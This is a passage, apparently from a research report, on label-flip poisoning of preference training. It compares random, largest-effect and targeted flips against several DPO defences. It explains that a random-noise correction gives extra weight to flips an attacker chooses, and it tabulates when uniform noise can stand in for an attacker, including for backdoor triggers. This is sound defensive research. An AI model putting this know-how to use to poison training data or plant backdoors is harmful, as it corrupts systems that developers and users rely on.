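Yang, Xu and Lai compared random and chosen flips at the same budget of 48,000 out of 160,000 pairs, or 30%, which they describe as a severe stress test. They selected flips at random, by largest effect, or to push the model towards a target. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the cleanly trained model's choices among 100 candidate answers, so lower is better.

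| Training method | Random flips | Largest-effect flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Correction for random noise | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming with a penalty on large changes | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Method for shifts in the data (WDPO) | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

A tester who used only random flips would choose the correction for random noise, which is the worst method in the table against both attacks. At a noise rate of 30%, it multiplies the loss for each given label by 1.75 and subtracts 0.75 times the loss for the opposite label. The corrected loss, averaged over random flips, equals the loss on clean labels. When an attacker chooses the flips, the errors no longer cancel, and the correction gives extra weight to the labels the attacker flipped.

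Trimming also did slightly worse than no defence against the targeted attack, because it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs. This is compatible with the guarantee, which limits the damage but does not ensure an improvement in every case. The models were small, with 384 fixed features, so the figures may not apply to full language models.

### When uniform noise can stand in for an attacker

Uniform noise is a reasonable substitute for an attacker in only a few cases. Entries in the table are for equal numbers of flips and the same radius unless otherwise noted.

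| Learner | Harm measured | Is uniform noise an adequate stand-in? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolating classifier, inputs in separate groups, poisoner able to expose most of them | Lowest possible adversarial risk | Yes, on average within a factor of about 1.6 to 2.5 |
| Interpolating classifier, small targets or a hub | Lowest possible adversarial risk | No, unless the random corrupter gets more flips and, for a hub, up to twice the radius |
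| Neural network that fits the wrong labels | Actual adversarial risk | Unknown, for lack of a direct comparison |
| Majority vote with many examples per region | Test error or adversarial risk | No, because scattered flips do almost nothing and concentrated ones capture whole regions |
| Support vector machine, small budget | Test error | No, because chosen flips can add many times more error |
| Neural network with a possible backdoor | Response to a trigger | No, because the attack needs a consistent pattern |
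| Log-linear model trained on preferences | Distance from the cleanly trained model | No, because the best defence against random flips can be the worst against chosen ones |
| Any learner with a certificate for N flips | Ordinary predictions | Not needed up to N flips, because the certificate covers every choice |
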